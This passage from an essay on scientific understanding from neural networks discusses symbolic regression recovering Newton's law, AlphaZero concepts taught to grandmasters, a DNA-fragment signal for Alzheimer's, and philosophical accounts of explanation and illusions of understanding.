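A formula is easier to think with than a map, and symbolic regression can sometimes extract one from a network. The program combines variables and operations such as +, × and powers, keeps the combinations that fit best, and varies them again. Longer formulas nearly always fit a little better, so it also has to weigh accuracy against length. Suppose part of a network returns 1.00, 0.26 and 0.06 for two bodies at distances of 1, 2 and 4. After choosing the best constants for each candidate, we get:

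| Formula | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| F = a | 0.16 |
| F = a/r | 0.024 |
| F = a/r² | 0.000034 |
| F = a/r² + b | 0.000029 |

The third formula reduces the error about 700-fold compared with the second. The fourth needs another constant and barely reduces the error further, so the program would recommend the third.

Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, then ran symbolic regression on the part that computes how one body affects another. The regression returned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The researchers had not supplied the masses, so the network had to estimate them along with the force.

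They had also built much of the physics into the network. It was a graph, with a connection between each pair of bodies to represent the force between them. They built in Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, his third, that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions, and the assumption that the laws are the same in every place and direction. The remaining unknown was how the force depends on distance and mass. The data also relied on theory, because astronomers calculate such tables of positions by fitting gravitational equations to observations. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart sums this up as "explanation in, explanation out".

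That seems fair, but it makes the result more informative. When Vafa and colleagues ran a similar search on a transformer with none of this structure, they got a formula of nested cosines. The comparison suggests that symbolic regression works when people have already designed one part of the network to compute one physical quantity. But an investigator of the X-ray network doesn't know what the parts should be.

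### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn ideas from a network that no person taught it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for ideas that chess players might not have. Each candidate concept was a direction in the activations that separated lines of play AlphaZero chose from lines it had considered and rejected, while involving as few neurons as possible.

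The researchers kept a candidate concept only if it passed two tests. First, after training on positions that illustrated the concept, an earlier, weaker version of the network had to choose better moves in new positions of the same kind. Second, the concept had to be easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

In the final test, four top grandmasters solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new set, by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

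This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each phase had only about a dozen puzzles, so the gain of 6 points may be a single puzzle. No control group practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may come from warming up or from learning what sort of move the researchers wanted. A solution counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's choice, which is reasonable for a program of that strength. The players also had to work out each concept from moves, without an explanation in words, and someone can learn to find such moves without being able to explain why they are good. In chess, at least, a player who doubts a move can test it by playing out the replies.

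### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, which builds models of biological data, trained a large model on this DNA and its chemical marks, and the model could help distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire investigated what the model's predictions depended on, and the two companies reported in January 2026 that much of the signal came from the length of the DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but the companies said nobody had proposed it as a sign of Alzheimer's.

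They then tested the idea without the large model, as Duede recommends. They built a much simpler classifier around fragment length and applied it to a separate group of patients. They reported that it generalized better to this group than classifiers based on other known signals in this kind of DNA. Testing on a second group makes it less likely that the pattern was an accident of the first.

Larger studies of people whose diagnosis is still uncertain would be needed to show that a blood test based on this result would help doctors. The result also does not explain how the disease would change the fragments. It plausibly could, because fragment length depends on how cells die and which enzymes cut up their DNA. But length also depends on how a laboratory handles the blood. If a sample stands too long, white blood cells burst and add long pieces of their own DNA. If clinics handle patients'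 samples differently from those of healthy volunteers, the fragments could differ for reasons unrelated to the brain. Researchers could test for this by splitting each sample and processing the halves differently.

### When is it an explanation?

Beisbart proposes five conditions for understanding why something happened, designed to fit most existing accounts of understanding. A person must have an explanation, which for Beisbart is an argument that includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and leaves out what is irrelevant. The explanation must be largely correct. The person must accept it, have good grounds for doing so, and be able to work with it, for example by inferring what would happen if the causes were different.

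Someone who only runs a network usually fails at the first step of explaining its predictions. If a network predicts a thunderstorm, we can write the prediction as an argument: the air now has these temperatures and pressures, the weather develops as the network's function says, so there will be a storm. The second premise may contain a law of nature, but nobody can tell from this description. A user may reasonably trust that it does without knowing the law, just as someone may trust that a friend knows the way to a party without knowing the way themselves.

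Long experience with a network doesn't necessarily help someone explain what it predicts. A meteorologist might run the network so often that she can guess its forecasts and how they would change with warmer air. Beisbart would credit her with some understanding of how features of the weather go together, but not of why the storm occurred, because her guesses don't come from an explanation. The ophthalmologists who learned to recognise men's retinas are in a similar position, and perhaps the grandmasters are too.

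Among the cases here, the knot theorem meets all five conditions most clearly. Mathematicians have a proof that they can check and use to predict which knots will deviate most from the rule. But the explanation depends on surfaces, about which the network had no information. Newton's law, which people already had, also meets the conditions. For retinas and DNA fragments, researchers have gone from opaque predictions to facts they can confirm without the network. Each fact still needs its own explanation, much as Balmer's formula did.

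Beisbart leaves open whether a network that predicted correctly across an extremely wide range of cases would have to contain an explanation. He thinks most present networks cover too narrow a range to support this inference. Even if the inference were justified, it would show only that an explanation existed, and someone would still have to find it.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists may not notice what they are missing when AI gives them accurate predictions and attractive explanations. They draw on research into the *illusion of explanatory depth*, including a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. People in the study rated how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and locks, then lowered their ratings after trying to write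 out how the objects work. The people who saw a bird in a map of edges were similarly overconfident in their understanding.

They also describe an illusion of breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. Symbolic regression can't find a formula that needs an operation that isn't on its list. Delavari and colleagues could test only differences that someone had noticed in the maps, and the knot theorists could find only relations among the measurements they supplied. A third illusion is that an AI tool has no point of view, when it carries over the choices of the people who built it and produced its data.

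Messeri and Crockett argue from psychology and the history of science, and did not measure how often researchers who use AI fall for these illusions. Their warning is still useful because the first illusion is easy to test for. Rozenblit and Keil's volunteers discovered how little they knew when they had to write down what they knew. A researcher who believes that fragment length explains the model's success with Alzheimer's disease could try to write out the steps from a dying brain cell to a shorter or longer piece of DNA in the blood, and say which step to block in order to change the length.
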